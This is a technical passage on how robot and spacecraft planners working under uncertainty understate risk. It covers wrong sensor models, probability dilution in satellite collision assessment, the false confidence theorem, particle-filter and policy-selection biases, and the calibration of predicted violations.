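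Earlier theorems, such as those in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018), showed that costs converge as the model approaches the truth, but typically did not give a rate. Whether costs converge, and how fast, depends on the type of error. Demirci and colleagues show by counterexample that their bounds fail if the sensor error is measured in a weaker way than total variation. The bounds can fail even when the real readings are numerically close to the assumed ones, because a policy may react very differently to two nearly equal readings.

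A wrong initial belief, or prior, does less lasting damage than a wrong sensor model. Suppose the robot's detector works as specified, but half of all storerooms have spills and the robot assumes one in five do. The true odds of a spill start at 1 to 1, and the robot's at 1 to 4. Each clear reading divides both by nine, so the true odds are always four times the robot's. After two clear readings, the true probability is 1.2% and the robot's is 0.31%. After four, they are 0.015% and 0.004%, which is too small a difference to matter much.

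When the robot has the correct prior but uses the aged detector, each clear reading multiplies the ratio of the true odds of a spill to the robot's odds by four, because the real miss rate is four times the assumed one. The true odds are 16 times the robot's odds after two clear readings and 256 times after four. If the detector misses more than half of all spills, most readings in a room with a spill are clear, and a robot that keeps scanning there becomes practically certain that the floor is clean.

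The bounds of Demirci and colleagues show the same pattern. In their comparison of the two models' best achievable costs, the error in the prior is counted once, while the model error is multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For the long-run average cost, the bound does not include the error in the prior if $K_2$ is below 1 in both models, but it still includes the sensor error because the agent interprets every new reading with the wrong probabilities.

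A sufficient condition for $K_2 < 1$ is

$$(1-\delta_T)(3-2\delta_Z) < 1$$

The number $\delta_T$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on the present one, and 0 if some two states can never lead to the same next state. $\delta_Z$ is the corresponding overlap between the distributions of sensor readings in different states. The second factor is never above 3, so the condition holds with any sensor if $\delta_T$ exceeds 2/3. The condition fails in the storeroom, where a spill does not move between scans and $\delta_T$ is 0. There the wrong prior fades only because informative readings accumulate.

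Readings cannot correct every wrong prior. A robot that initially assigns zero probability to a spill will still do so after any number of alarms, unless its transition function allows new spills. *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) reviews two kinds of condition under which further readings correct a wrong prior. In one, the state mixes strongly over time. In the other, the wrong prior is compatible with the true one in what it treats as possible, and the readings meet further conditions.

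They also prove that, under mild conditions, the best achievable cost changes continuously with the prior if the error in the prior is measured in total variation. The cost can jump if the prior is close only in the sense that its outcomes lie near the true ones. In their counterexample, an object is at position 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensor reports the position correctly half of the time and otherwise reports 0. The agent guesses the position, and its cost is the squared error of the guess.

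Suppose the agent's prior puts the first position at $1/n$ instead of 0, where $n$ is very large. In this model, a reading of 0 can only mean that the signal dropped out, so the agent guesses a point about halfway between the two positions. In reality, a reading of 0 comes from an object at 0 two times out of three, and the best guess is 1/3. The agent's planned cost approaches 1/8 as the offset shrinks, but its actual cost approaches 3/16, which is 50% higher. The best policy for the true prior has a cost of 1/6. (Kara and Yüksel give 3/16 as the limit of the planned cost, but their calculation uses the true prior's probabilities. The jump that they set out to show is there with either figure.)

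The example matters for agents that learn a prior from data. As the sample grows, the observed frequencies approach the true distribution in the weaker sense, but for continuous quantities they generally do not approach it in total variation. This problem does not arise when there are finitely many states, as in the storeroom.

### The largest error that a policy tolerates

A designer often has a policy and a rough idea of how the sensor might degrade, but no measured value of $e$. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore reverse the calculation. The designer supplies a policy and the largest acceptable loss of value, and an algorithm finds the largest deviation $\delta$ for which the loss stays acceptable under every observation model whose probabilities all lie within $\delta$ of the assumed ones. The paper calls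 this the Policy Observation Robustness Problem. For a detector with two possible readings, $\delta$ is the same as $e$. Robust planning instead starts from a given set of models and looks for a policy.

Suppose the storeroom's owner will accept up to 100 violations in 10,000 deliveries. The search can use bisection:

1. It tries $\delta = 0.5$. The worst detector within this range misses 60% of spills, which gives 720 violations, so 0.5 is too large.
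2. It tries 0.25, which gives 245 violations, and then 0.125, which gives 101. Both are too large.
3. It tries 0.0625, which gives 53. This is acceptable, so the answer lies between 0.0625 and 0.125.
4. It keeps halving the interval and converges on 0.124, which corresponds to a miss rate of 22.4%.

Bisection works because the sets of models are nested. Every detector within 0.0625 of the assumed one is also within 0.125 of it, so increasing $\delta$ can never improve the worst case. If one value of $\delta$ fails, all larger values fail too. About 24 halvings reach the tolerance of one ten-millionth that Kraske and colleagues use in most of their experiments.

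The coupling bound guarantees no more than 80 violations beyond the planned 20 only if the deviation $e$ is at most 0.02. The policy actually keeps the excess to 80 or fewer at deviations up to six times as large, because it enters only when both readings are clear.

The search requires a worst-case calculation at each trial value, and how hard this is depends on which kinds of deviation are possible. A fixed deviation, which Kraske and colleagues call "sticky", depends only on the state and the action, as in a detector that always misses 40% of spills. A history-dependent or "non-sticky" deviation can also vary with what has happened so far, as in the detector that repeats its first reading. History-dependent deviations include all fixed ones, so the tolerated $\delta$ is never larger for them than for fixed deviations.

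Guarding against deviations is computationally easier when they can respond to the whole history. Kraske and colleagues represent the policy as a controller with a finite number of memory states. They prove that the worst history-dependent deviation needs to depend only on the controller's current memory state. The algorithm can then choose the worst probabilities separately for each combination of world state and memory state, in time that grows polynomially with the number of combinations.

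Fixed deviations do not allow separate choices, because the same sensor probabilities must apply wherever the state and action are the same. A change that increases the loss in one situation may reduce it in another. The problem is NP-hard. The best guarantee is a running time at most exponential in the number of uncertain probabilities. On a six-step version of a standard test problem, the history-dependent calculation took about a hundredth of a second, while the fixed one ran out of memory.

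Their example of the difference is a rover that can take either a short corridor, which may contain impassable sand, or a longer, safe route. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.1 for taking the longer route. The rover can cross the sand if the grains are either large and smooth or small and angular. It measures their size and then their texture, each with some error.

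Suppose the sand grains in the corridor are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck there. If the rover has correctly read the size as "large", it enters the corridor after a false reading of "smooth". If it has misread the size as "small", it enters after a correct reading of "angular". A fixed deviation that makes "smooth" more likely therefore causes harm in the first case and prevents it in the second. A history-dependent deviation can make the harmful reading more likely in both cases.

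With $\delta = 0.1$, the policy's worst value is 0.8521 for fixed deviations and 0.8466 for history-dependent ones. If the designer accepts a 10% loss of value, the largest tolerated deviations are 0.1078 and 0.1006, respectively. The history-dependent calculation is easier and, in this case, only slightly more cautious than the exact calculation for fixed deviations.

Kraske and colleagues also simulated a fuller version of the rover's journey 10,000 times, with an accepted loss of 20% and a tolerated deviation of 0.2. Under the worst-case readings, the rover took the longer route more often when the corridor was passable, but it still reached the target as often as before. When the corridor was impassable, it drove into the sand more often.

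Tolerance for errors in the observation model varies widely between tasks. In the tiger problem, a standard test in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and then opens a door, a near-optimal policy can lose 5% of its value when the model deviates by only 0.0031. In a test where a rover decides which rocks to sample, the same loss takes a deviation of 0.1413, and even arbitrary readings reduce the policy's value by only 35%.

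The method assumes that the transition function and initial belief are correct, and it excludes readings that the original model treats as impossible. It also measures a loss of total value, so a policy that collects more reward while causing more violations could pass unless the designer defines value in terms of violations.

### Whether any guarantee survives

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) are more pessimistic about wrong models. In their system, a separate program performs exact Bayesian updates, and a large language model chooses each action from the resulting belief alone. They prove that this combination has the same value in the real environment as in the corresponding belief model if the program has the correct transition and observation probabilities. When the program's model is "outright misspecified", they write, "none of the guarantees survive".

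Exact guarantees require a correct observation model. If the storeroom detector's miss rate differs from the assumed 10%, the planned and realized costs are no longer equal. The coupling bound is also a guarantee, but it weakens gradually as the error grows. It requires only that the agent's choices depend on the history in the same way in both systems, so it also covers a language model that acts on a wrong belief.

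The tiger problem, one of the two tasks in their experiments, illustrates how quickly the bound loosens as the model's error grows. Each run has at most 20 steps, and the model assumes that the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If the real accuracy were 84%, the bound would allow the probability of opening the wrong door to rise by at most 18 percentage points. At 80%, it would allow a rise of 64 points, which makes it nearly useless. The bound would be much tighter for a policy that listens only two or three times before opening a door.

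Chattopadhayay and Halder make a weaker claim about models learned from data, which is that soundness in the true environment is only as strong as the model's fidelity. The continuous bounds support this weaker claim. The stronger claim holds when errors are so large that $e$ is close to 1, such as when a sensor mostly produces readings to which the model gives zero probability. Their experiments test neither claim, because the program always had the observation probabilities of the simulated environment.

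Their program flags any reading to which its model assigns zero probability, because such a reading proves the model wrong. The aged storeroom detector would never trigger this check, because it gives only clear readings and alarms, and the model gives both a nonzero probability in every room.

Using a continuous bound requires a value for $e$, which has to come from cases where the true state is known. About 3,500 readings in separate rooms with known spills would be enough to estimate a miss rate near 10% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

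## How vague beliefs, shortcuts and policy search understate risk

A robot can understate its risk even if its sensor is exactly as accurate as its model assumes. The readings may be too vague to reveal a danger, the software may approximate the belief badly, or engineers may choose a policy because its estimated risk happened to be low. The best-studied case of vague readings comes from spaceflight, where operators use a computed probability of collision to decide whether to move a satellite.

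### Probability dilution

When two objects in orbit are due to pass close to each other, tracking data give an estimate of how far apart they will be. The standard calculation uses the plane at right angles to their relative motion. Suppose that the estimated position has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ along each axis of this plane, and that the objects collide if their centres pass within a combined radius $r$. If the estimated miss distance is $d$ and $\sigma$ is much larger than $r$, the probability of collision is about

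$$P_c \approx \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is the density of the belief at the point of collision, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)/2\pi\sigma^2$, multiplied by the area $\pi r^2$ in which the objects would touch.

For $r = 20$ m and $d = 200$ m, the probability is 0.27% when $\sigma$ is 100 m. With much worse tracking data, $\sigma$ might be 2,000 m, and the probability falls to 0.005%. Engineers call this effect probability dilution. As the data get worse, the computed risk rises to a peak of 0.37% when $\sigma$ is about 141 m, then falls towards zero.

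A low probability can therefore arise in two ways. At $\sigma = 50$ m it is about 0.003%, because good data place the objects well apart. At 2,000 m it is similar, but only because the belief is spread so widely that little of it falls within the 20 m collision distance. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare this with two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows the cars are on opposite sides can be confident that they are not adjacent. Someone who knows only that both are in the car park would also think they are unlikely to be adjacent, but better information could easily show that they are.

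Operators typically move a satellite when the computed collision probability exceeds 0.01%. At $\sigma = 2{,}000$ m, this probability cannot exceed 0.005% for any estimated distance, since the exponential factor is at most 1. Operators using this threshold would therefore never move the satellite, even before a real collision.

With better data, the alarm catches some collisions. If the objects are on course for a direct hit, the factor $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, because $d$ varies with the tracking errors. An alarm with threshold $T$ therefore sounds with probability

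$$1 - \frac{2T\sigma^2}{r^2}$$

or never, if this is negative. The table uses $r = 20$ m and $T = 0.01\%$.

| $\sigma$ | $P_c$ at an estimated 200 m | Highest possible $P_c$ | Chance of an alarm before a direct hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.003% | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| 100 m | 0.27% | 2.0% | 99.5% |
| 500 m | 0.074% | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| 1,000 m | 0.020% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 2,000 m | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0% |

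*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) made this calculation for a higher threshold of 0.044%, which a NASA group used to mark high-risk encounters. If $\sigma$ is 10 times the combined radius, the threshold identifies 91% of impending direct hits. At 20 times the radius it identifies 65%, and beyond about 34 times it identifies none. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 m, 34 times the radius is only 170 m, while the uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres more than a week before the encounter.

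Data from real missions show a similar pattern. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman averaged the chance of an alarm over each of three missions' encounters from 2021 to 2024, using the 0.01% threshold one day before closest approach. The average was 71% for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for FGRST. These figures assume direct hits and a correct model of the tracking errors, and they cover only tracked objects.

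### Missed collisions and calibrated beliefs

Dilution is consistent with the earlier result that belief costs and true costs agree on average. Suppose satellites have a million encounters with $\sigma = 2{,}000$ m, and the computed probabilities are calibrated. At most 50 encounters then end in a collision, as the computed probabilities imply, but the alarm misses all of these collisions.

When the computed risk is low, the chance of a collision here is at most 0.005%, yet every collision occurs at a low computed risk. Calibration controls only how often low-risk cases end in a collision. Similarly, if 2% of storerooms have spills, a robot that has no spill detector and a 3% risk limit will enter every room and drive into every spill, even though its 2% belief is calibrated.

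An operator needs the first probability to estimate how many collisions to expect, and the second to estimate how many of them the alarm will prevent. Balch and colleagues say that dilution causes a "severe and persistent underestimation of collision risk exposure". If the beliefs are calibrated, this is true of the collisions the alarm misses but not of the total number of collisions.

The beliefs themselves may be poorly calibrated. Morris and colleagues show that the standard formula relies on a flat prior, which treats all true miss positions in the plane as equally likely before any tracking. Over an infinite plane, this prior makes a collision almost impossible from the start. If real encounters include a larger share of collision courses, the formula understates the risk. For example, if collision courses were 250 times as common in an operator's population as the prior implies, the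 0.005% would really be about 1.2%.

The flat prior should therefore make the total risk too low, but Morris and colleagues did not find this when they added up the computed risks of each satellite's encounters. The total for NOAA 20 was about the same as the estimate from a separate model of debris density, and the total for ICESat-2 was much higher than the model's estimate. Either the totals or the model's estimates could be wrong, and there have been too few collisions to check them against.

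The source of the uncertainty also matters. Balch and colleagues imagine a tumbling satellite that will certainly collide unless its course changes, and whose faulty thruster can push only in random directions. A more variable push makes a collision less likely because it changes where the satellite goes, whereas tracking it again with a worse radar changes only the estimate.

### The false confidence theorem

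Balch and colleagues prove that something like dilution affects nearly every probability distribution that analysts use for a fixed but unknown quantity. They assume that the distribution has a density, and that for almost any data the density has a finite maximum. Take any true value $\theta$, any small $\alpha$ and any probability $p$ below 1. There is then a set of values $A$ that excludes $\theta$, but to which the belief gives at least $1-\alpha$ with probability at least $p$. The proof has three steps:

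1. The maximum density varies with the data, but some number $\eta$ is large enough that the maximum stays below it with probability at least $p$.
2. Draw a region around $\theta$ of size $\alpha/\eta$. Whenever the density stays below $\eta$, the belief in this region is at most $\eta \times \alpha/\eta = \alpha$.
3. Let $A$ be everything outside the region. Probabilities add up to 1, so the belief in $A$ is at least $1-\alpha$, although $A$ does not contain the true value.

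If a robot measures its position along a corridor with a standard deviation of 1 m, its probability density never exceeds 0.4 per metre, so its belief always assigns at least 99% probability to the false proposition that it is more than 1.25 cm from its true position. This is harmless because nobody asks about that interval, and only someone who already knew the true position could pick it out. In the satellite case, the false proposition is that the objects will miss each other. Their size fixes that proposition in advance, and operators care about it. The theorem alone therefore does not show that a belief is unsafe. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check, case by case, whether the affected propositions matter in practice.

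They trace the problem to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1. With poor data, an analyst has little reason to believe in a collision, but additivity turns that into strong belief in a miss. They propose using a belief function instead, which can give little support to both a collision and a miss. In practice, an operator would draw an ellipse around the estimated position, large enough to contain the true position in, for example, 95% of cases. The operator would move the satellite if the ellipse overlaps the collision zone. This rule limits the share of real collisions that the operator fails to detect, whatever the quality of the data.

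### Replies from statisticians and operators

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) agree that the usual calculation misleads, but they do not blame probability distributions as such. They propose a confidence distribution, which looks like a belief but must have the right error rates over repeated data for each fixed true value. Here, the confidence in a collision is the chance of estimating a distance at least as large as the observed one if the true distance were exactly $r$.

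They tested both methods on simulated objects with a combined radius of 2 and a true distance of 1.99, so the objects only just collided. For each noise level they drew 100,000 pairs of measurements. As the noise increased, the usual calculation gave higher confidence in a miss. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only about 5% of cases at every noise level. Its average confidence in a miss was about 50%, which is reasonable for a collision this marginal.

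In the earlier example with $\sigma = 2{,}000$ m and $d = 200$ m, this method gives 99.5% confidence in a collision, compared with a computed probability of 0.005%. The 99.5% means that the data are entirely compatible with a collision, but they are compatible with almost anything. It is not the chance of a collision, since nearly all such encounters end harmlessly. The method controls the chance of declaring an encounter safe when it will end in a collision, but its output can't be read as a frequency of collisions.

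Martin, Balch and Ferson replied that the theorem also applies to confidence distributions. Lee and Lee (2023) dispute this in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, because the confidence distribution can assign positive confidence to a distance of exactly zero. It then has no finite maximum density there, so the proof fails. They show that when the true distance is zero, no false proposition has a probability above $\alpha$ of getting confidence of $1-\alpha$ or more.

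This result is narrower than their claim that the theorem cannot apply to the satellite problem. Lee and Lee acknowledge that if the true distance is 1, for example, the false proposition "the distance is not 1" gets full confidence. They reply that only the proposition of interest needs protection. They prove this protection for "the objects will miss" at every true distance that would be a collision, which is enough for the satellite operator.

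They also criticize the non-additive alternative with a "null belief theorem". For any true value, there is an interval that contains it but will very probably get a belief of zero. If the true distance equals the combined radius, the belief in a collision is zero half the time, so an operator who dismissed a collision whenever that belief was low would miss at least half of such cases. But under the ellipse rule of Balch and colleagues, the operator moves the satellite unless the belief in a miss is high enough, so the objection does not apply.

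Operators' main objection is that manoeuvres carry risks of their own, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupt scientific work. Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low diluted probability does not show whether a satellite is safe, but they still recommend treating it like any other low probability and leaving the satellite where it is. About 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track, and operators accept that risk with every launch. In their view, it would be inconsistent to require a manoeuvre whenever the data are ambiguous.

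They tested two more cautious rules on about 11,000 encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. Two days ahead, the usual rule required a manoeuvre in 48 diluted encounters. A rule based on the maximum probability, which shrinks the uncertainty until the computed risk peaks, required one in 95. The ellipse rule at the 95% level required one in 364 encounters. It required 6.4 times as many manoeuvres as the usual rule three days ahead, and 10.2 times as many one day ahead.

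The conjunction service Satcat uses the maximum probability for diluted cases, but this rule can still miss most collisions. At $\sigma = 2{,}000$ m, it triggers an alarm for estimated distances up to about 1,200 m, but only 17% of direct hits produce an estimate that small. The 95% ellipse would catch 95% of direct hits, but it would require a manoeuvre whenever the estimate is below about 4.9 km.

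The operators' argument is about what to do about missed collisions, not whether they occur. Hejduk and Newman later helped calculate the detection rates of 39% to 71%. In that work, Morris and colleagues also examine a test whose default assumption is a direct hit, rejected only when the data make one implausible. At a threshold of 0.01%, the test would detect 99.99% of direct hits, but preliminary NASA figures suggest it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. Morris and colleagues point out that a threshold of 10% or higher could still match the current rule's detection rate. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (2024), Hejduk and Snow complain that many proposed replacements are developed only in theory. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) keeps collision probability as the measure for its requirements.

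Dilution can affect any robot that has to avoid a small danger whose location is very uncertain. Researchers have also reported it in a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd.

### Beliefs that lose a dangerous state

The satellite calculation at least starts from a complete belief, but robots often have to approximate theirs because an exact update over all possible positions takes too long. A common choice is a Gaussian, which has only one peak. It cannot represent the belief of the office robot described by Kaelbling and colleagues when the robot could have been in the same corner of either of two floors.

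Suppose a robot in a long corridor has passed one of two identical doorways. It assigns 90% probability to being near the 10 m mark and 10% to being near the 30 m mark, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m around each. An open stairwell lies between 32 m and 34 m, and the robot is about to drive 3 m forward. The full belief gives a risk of falling of about 9.5%, if the drive adds no error. Software that keeps only the likelier position computes almost no risk. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the full belief has a standard deviation of 6 m and gives 0.16%, because it spreads probability over many places where the robot cannot be.

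That spreading can also overstate risk. If the stairwell were between 19 m and 21 m, the risk computed from the Gaussian would be 9%, although the robot would almost certainly be nowhere near it. Whether the approximation is safe depends on where the hazard is relative to the merged peaks.

Particle filters can represent beliefs with several peaks. They replace the belief with a set of sample states, called particles, and estimate risk from the share of particles in dangerous states. If a dangerous state has probability $q$, a set of $N$ independent particles misses it with probability $(1-q)^N$. With 150 particles, the set misses a 1% risk 22% of the time and a 0.1% risk 86% of the time.

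The estimate is still right on average, because the sets that contain a dangerous particle overstate a small risk. But these errors don't cancel out when the robot applies a threshold. With 150 particles, one dangerous particle gives an estimated risk of 0.67%, so under a 0.5% limit the robot acts only when it sees none. An action with a real risk of 1% therefore passes 22% of the time. If the robot drew fresh particles for each of ten such actions, it would have a 92% chance of finding at least one action that seemed risk-free.

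A lost state may also be hard to recover. Most particle filters repeatedly copy the particles that fit the readings and drop the others. If the last particle with a spill disappears and the filter doesn't add new particles, the robot's belief is as if its prior had given a spill zero probability.

A planner that samples possible future readings can also miss danger. Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2024 planner guarantees safety at any moment, but only with respect to the search tree it has built so far. If a reading that would reveal serious danger has a probability of 2%, then 100 independently sampled readings will miss it 13% of the time.

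### Deleting the unsafe part of a belief

Some planners remove dangerous states on purpose when they predict risk. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, show when this calculation is exact. The probability of a safe run is the probability of being safe now, multiplied at each later step by the probability of staying safe given safety so far. The later factors are averages over the readings that a surviving robot would receive, so the planner has to compute them from the safe states alone.

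Suppose 10% of the belief is unsafe at the first step, and 5% of the remaining belief is unsafe at the second. The probability of a safe run is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the risk is 14.5%. The planner can delete the unsafe states after the first step because the factor of 0.9 already accounts for them. If it deleted them without counting them, it would report a risk of only 5%.

When costs accumulate, the expected total has to include what happens after the first violation, unless a violation ends the run. If a robot has a 10% chance of being in a contaminated room, stays for ten minutes and incurs a cost of 1 for each contaminated minute, its expected cost is 1. A planner that deletes the contaminated states after the first minute calculates 0.1.

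Deleting unsafe states from the robot's actual belief between real steps requires evidence that the robot is safe. Zhitnikov and Indelman do this in their chance-constrained planners by assuming that the robot knows it has not collided. That is reasonable for a drone, which would notice a crash, but not for violations that the sensors don't detect. If a delivery robot crosses a patch of floor that has a 10% chance of having solvent on it, the robot can't tell from the fact that it is still moving whether it picked any up. The risk that it carries solvent into the next room is still 10%, but after the deletion the robot computes a risk of zero.

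The expected reward also differs between the full belief and its safe part. The full calculation averages over both failing and surviving runs, and the two groups receive different readings. Zhitnikov and Indelman describe an exact method that draws readings from the full belief and reweights them when it computes the safety constraint. Their faster approximation uses only the safe part for both purposes. The approximation's error in the expected reward is the probability of the unsafe part times the difference in reward between the two parts, so it shrinks as the required level of safety approaches 100%. Their analysis covers only two steps, follows only the most likely reading and assumes that the most likely state is safe.

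The simulations compared the faster method with a rule that keeps the unsafe part and applies a safety threshold to every sampled future belief. Each planner looked one step ahead as a robot moved past an obstacle. With a required safety of 90%, the robot collided in 19 of 50 runs with the faster method and in 2 of 50 with the other rule. At 70%, the counts were 39 and 7.

The faster method also averages safety over future readings, so these large differences do not measure the harm from deletion. At a required level of 70%, it accepts an action after which three equally likely readings would leave the robot with a 10%, 100% and 100% chance of being safe, which average 70%. The other rule can reject that action because of the first reading alone. A test of deletion would have to vary deletion and keep the averaging fixed.

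### Choosing among many policies

Selection can understate risk even when every individual estimate is unbiased. Suppose a team has 20 candidate policies, each of which causes a violation in 5% of runs. The team tests each policy in 200 simulated runs and accepts those with a violation rate of at most 3%, or six violations. A given policy passes with probability 12.4%. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

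$$1 - (1-0.124)^{20} \approx 0.93$$

The team will probably choose a policy that seems to meet the limit, although none does. The policy with the fewest violations will have about 4.7 on average, an apparent rate of 2.4%, which is less than half its true rate. It does better than the other 19 only by chance.

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse, in which decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value are disappointed on average. The lowest of several noisy risk estimates is likewise too low on average, because an estimate can be low either because the policy is safe or because of an error in its favour. The problem gets worse when the search rewards performance subject to a safety limit. Riskier policies are often faster, so the fastest policy that passes may well be a dangerous one whose risk the test underestimated.

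Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated risk understates risk more when there are more candidates, and less when each is tested for longer. The effect is also smaller when the candidates differ widely in their true risk, because those differences then outweigh luck in the estimates. If a planner compares thousands of policies using the same few hundred simulated runs, their estimates are not independent, but it can still choose a policy that only happens to do well on those runs.

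The remedy is to test the policy again in fresh runs after choosing it. In the example, the policy would pass a second test of 200 runs only 12.4% of the time, which reduces the chance of accepting a bad policy from 93% to about 11.5%. With 1,000 fresh runs and the same 3% limit, a policy with a 5% violation rate would pass only about 0.1% of the time, and one with a 2% rate would pass about 99% of the time.

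The fresh test has to stay separate from the search. If the team tries the next candidate on its list after each failure, it is selecting on the fresh test as well. The chance that any of the 20 candidates passes is still only about 2.5% with 1,000 new runs for each attempt, but it is 93% again with 200.

Fresh simulation runs remove the effect of lucky samples, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. If the simulator still assumes the original miss rate for the storeroom robot's aged detector, it will keep giving a violation rate of about 0.2%, however many deliveries it runs. The real rate is 3.2%, which is above a 3% limit.

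Policy search can also select policies whose risk the simulator understates. Suppose one policy causes violations in 4% of runs, both simulated and real, while another causes them in 1% of simulated runs but 8% of real ones. The search will favour the second policy, and testing it on new simulated runs won't reveal the error.

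## Simulations that compare predicted with observed violations

The true state in a simulation is known, so researchers can count violations that the robot does not detect and compare them with the risk it computed, but they rarely do. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) point out in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* that tests of risk-aware planners usually report collisions or completed tasks and take the planner's uncertainty estimates as given.

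### Scoring a predicted risk

The simplest comparison is between the average predicted risk and the share of cases with a violation. These can match even if the individual predictions are useless, so statisticians also score each prediction against its own outcome. Let $p_i$ be the predicted risk in case $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if there was a violation and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ cases, the Brier score and the log loss are

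$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-c_i)^2, \qquad \text{LL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[c_i\ln p_i + (1-c_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Lower is better for both scores. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that if the true risk is $q$, the expected score is lowest when the prediction $p$ equals $q$. The expected Brier score is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, where the first term remains even when $p = q$ and the second is the penalty for predicting the wrong risk.

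The log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A violation adds 4.6 to the sum after a predicted risk of 1% and 6.9 after a predicted risk of 0.1%, and it makes the score infinite after a predicted risk of zero. The storeroom robot with the aged detector predicts a 0.31% risk at each entry when the true risk is 4.7%. Its expected Brier score is 0.0468, which is 4% worse than the 0.0448 it would get with the correct miss rate. Its log loss is 0.275 instead of 0.190, which is 45% worse. When violations are rare, a Brier score can look good even though the robot understates its risk by a factor of 15.

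Another test examines the belief instead of the risk. The normalized estimation error squared, or NEES, compares the actual error in an estimate with the uncertainty the estimator reported:

$$\text{NEES} = e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the true and estimated positions, and $\Sigma$ is the reported covariance matrix. In one dimension, the NEES is the squared error divided by the reported variance. For a position in a plane with normally distributed errors, accurate uncertainty estimates give an average NEES of 2, with 95% of values below 6. If the real errors are twice as large as reported, the average is 8. A high average indicates overconfidence and a low one underconfidence, but the average does not show whether the errors occur near anything dangerous.

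### A planner with the correct model

Zaccaria and colleagues provide a reference case in which the planner has an exact model and an exact belief. An agent crosses a grid of 49 cells to reach a goal, and each step in an unsafe cell adds 1 to the safety cost. The agent moves as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise in a random direction. Its sensor reports one of five categories, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and many cells share a category. The sensor reports the correct category with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the five at random. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on expected total cost is about 0.692.

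The researchers used a standard POMDP solver to find a policy and ran it 50,000 times. The average cost in the true cells was 0.684, with a standard error of 0.002. Without the limit, the same solver produced a policy with a cost of 1.302.

This result shows that a planner with the correct model can meet its limit in the true state. The researchers chose the policy by its simulated cost in the true cells rather than by a cost computed from beliefs, so the result is not quite a test of a prediction. They did, however, measure the final figure on independent runs.

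Using the same grid and sensor as in the reference case, they also trained agents that compute their beliefs from a short window of recent observations. An agent that used only the latest observation exceeded the limit by 0.68, so its cost was about twice the limit. With a window of five observations, the excess was 0.24. Some of this excess may come from incomplete training, since the figures average over all 10,000 policies produced during training.

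### An average that hid near-certain collisions

Two older studies of robot arms show that an average collision rate can be a poor guide to individual tasks. In *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*, Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018) tested a planner called p-Chekov on a simulated Baxter robot, whose arm has seven joints. The planner starts with an ordinary collision-free path and estimates the collision risk at waypoints along it. If the risk is too high at some of them, it moves the path away from the obstacles there and tries again.

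The chance constraint allowed a 10% probability of collision per motion. The arm worked at a table with either a pole or a container on it. In each scene, the researchers chose 500 pairs of start and goal positions, planned a path for each pair and executed it 100 times with random noise in the motion and sensing. They first discarded pairs whose start or goal had an estimated risk above 15%.

A path counted as satisfying the constraint if it led to at most 15 collisions in 100 runs, or 150% of the limit. The tolerance allows for chance. A path with a true risk of exactly 10% would have more than 10 collisions in about 42% of such tests, but more than 15 in only about 4%. (The paper gives 44% and 6%.)

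With the pole, the average collision rate over all runs was 11.4%, close to the limit and well within the tolerance. But hardly any path had a risk near 10%. In 87.6% of the tasks, the path satisfied the constraint and the average collision rate was 0.08%. In the other 62 tasks (12.4%), the average collision rate was 88.5%.

Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2019), in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots*, found the same split with other sensors, noise levels and limits. The table combines results from both studies. "Filtered" means the researchers removed pairs with a risky start or goal.

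| Sensor, limit and cases | Scene | Cases within tolerance | Collision rate in those cases | Collision rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, 10%, filtered | Pole | 87.6% | 0.08% | 88.5% |
| Camera, 10%, filtered | Container | 82.2% | 0.11% | 88.0% |
| Camera, 10%, unfiltered | Pole | 77.5% | 0.13% | 91.7% |
| Camera, 10%, unfiltered | Container | 44.2% | 0.20% | 95.0% |
| Joint sensors, 5%, unfiltered | Pole | 91.6% | 0.01% | 86.3% |

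Reducing the noise to a quarter of its original level made failures less common but not less severe. In the unfiltered pole scene with the camera, the share of cases within tolerance rose from 77.5% to 85.3%, while the collision rate in the remaining cases rose from 91.7% to 96.2%. With joint sensors, tightening the limit from 10% to 5% barely changed the overall collision rate, which went from 7.70% to 7.63% with the pole and from 36.3% to 36.8% with the container.

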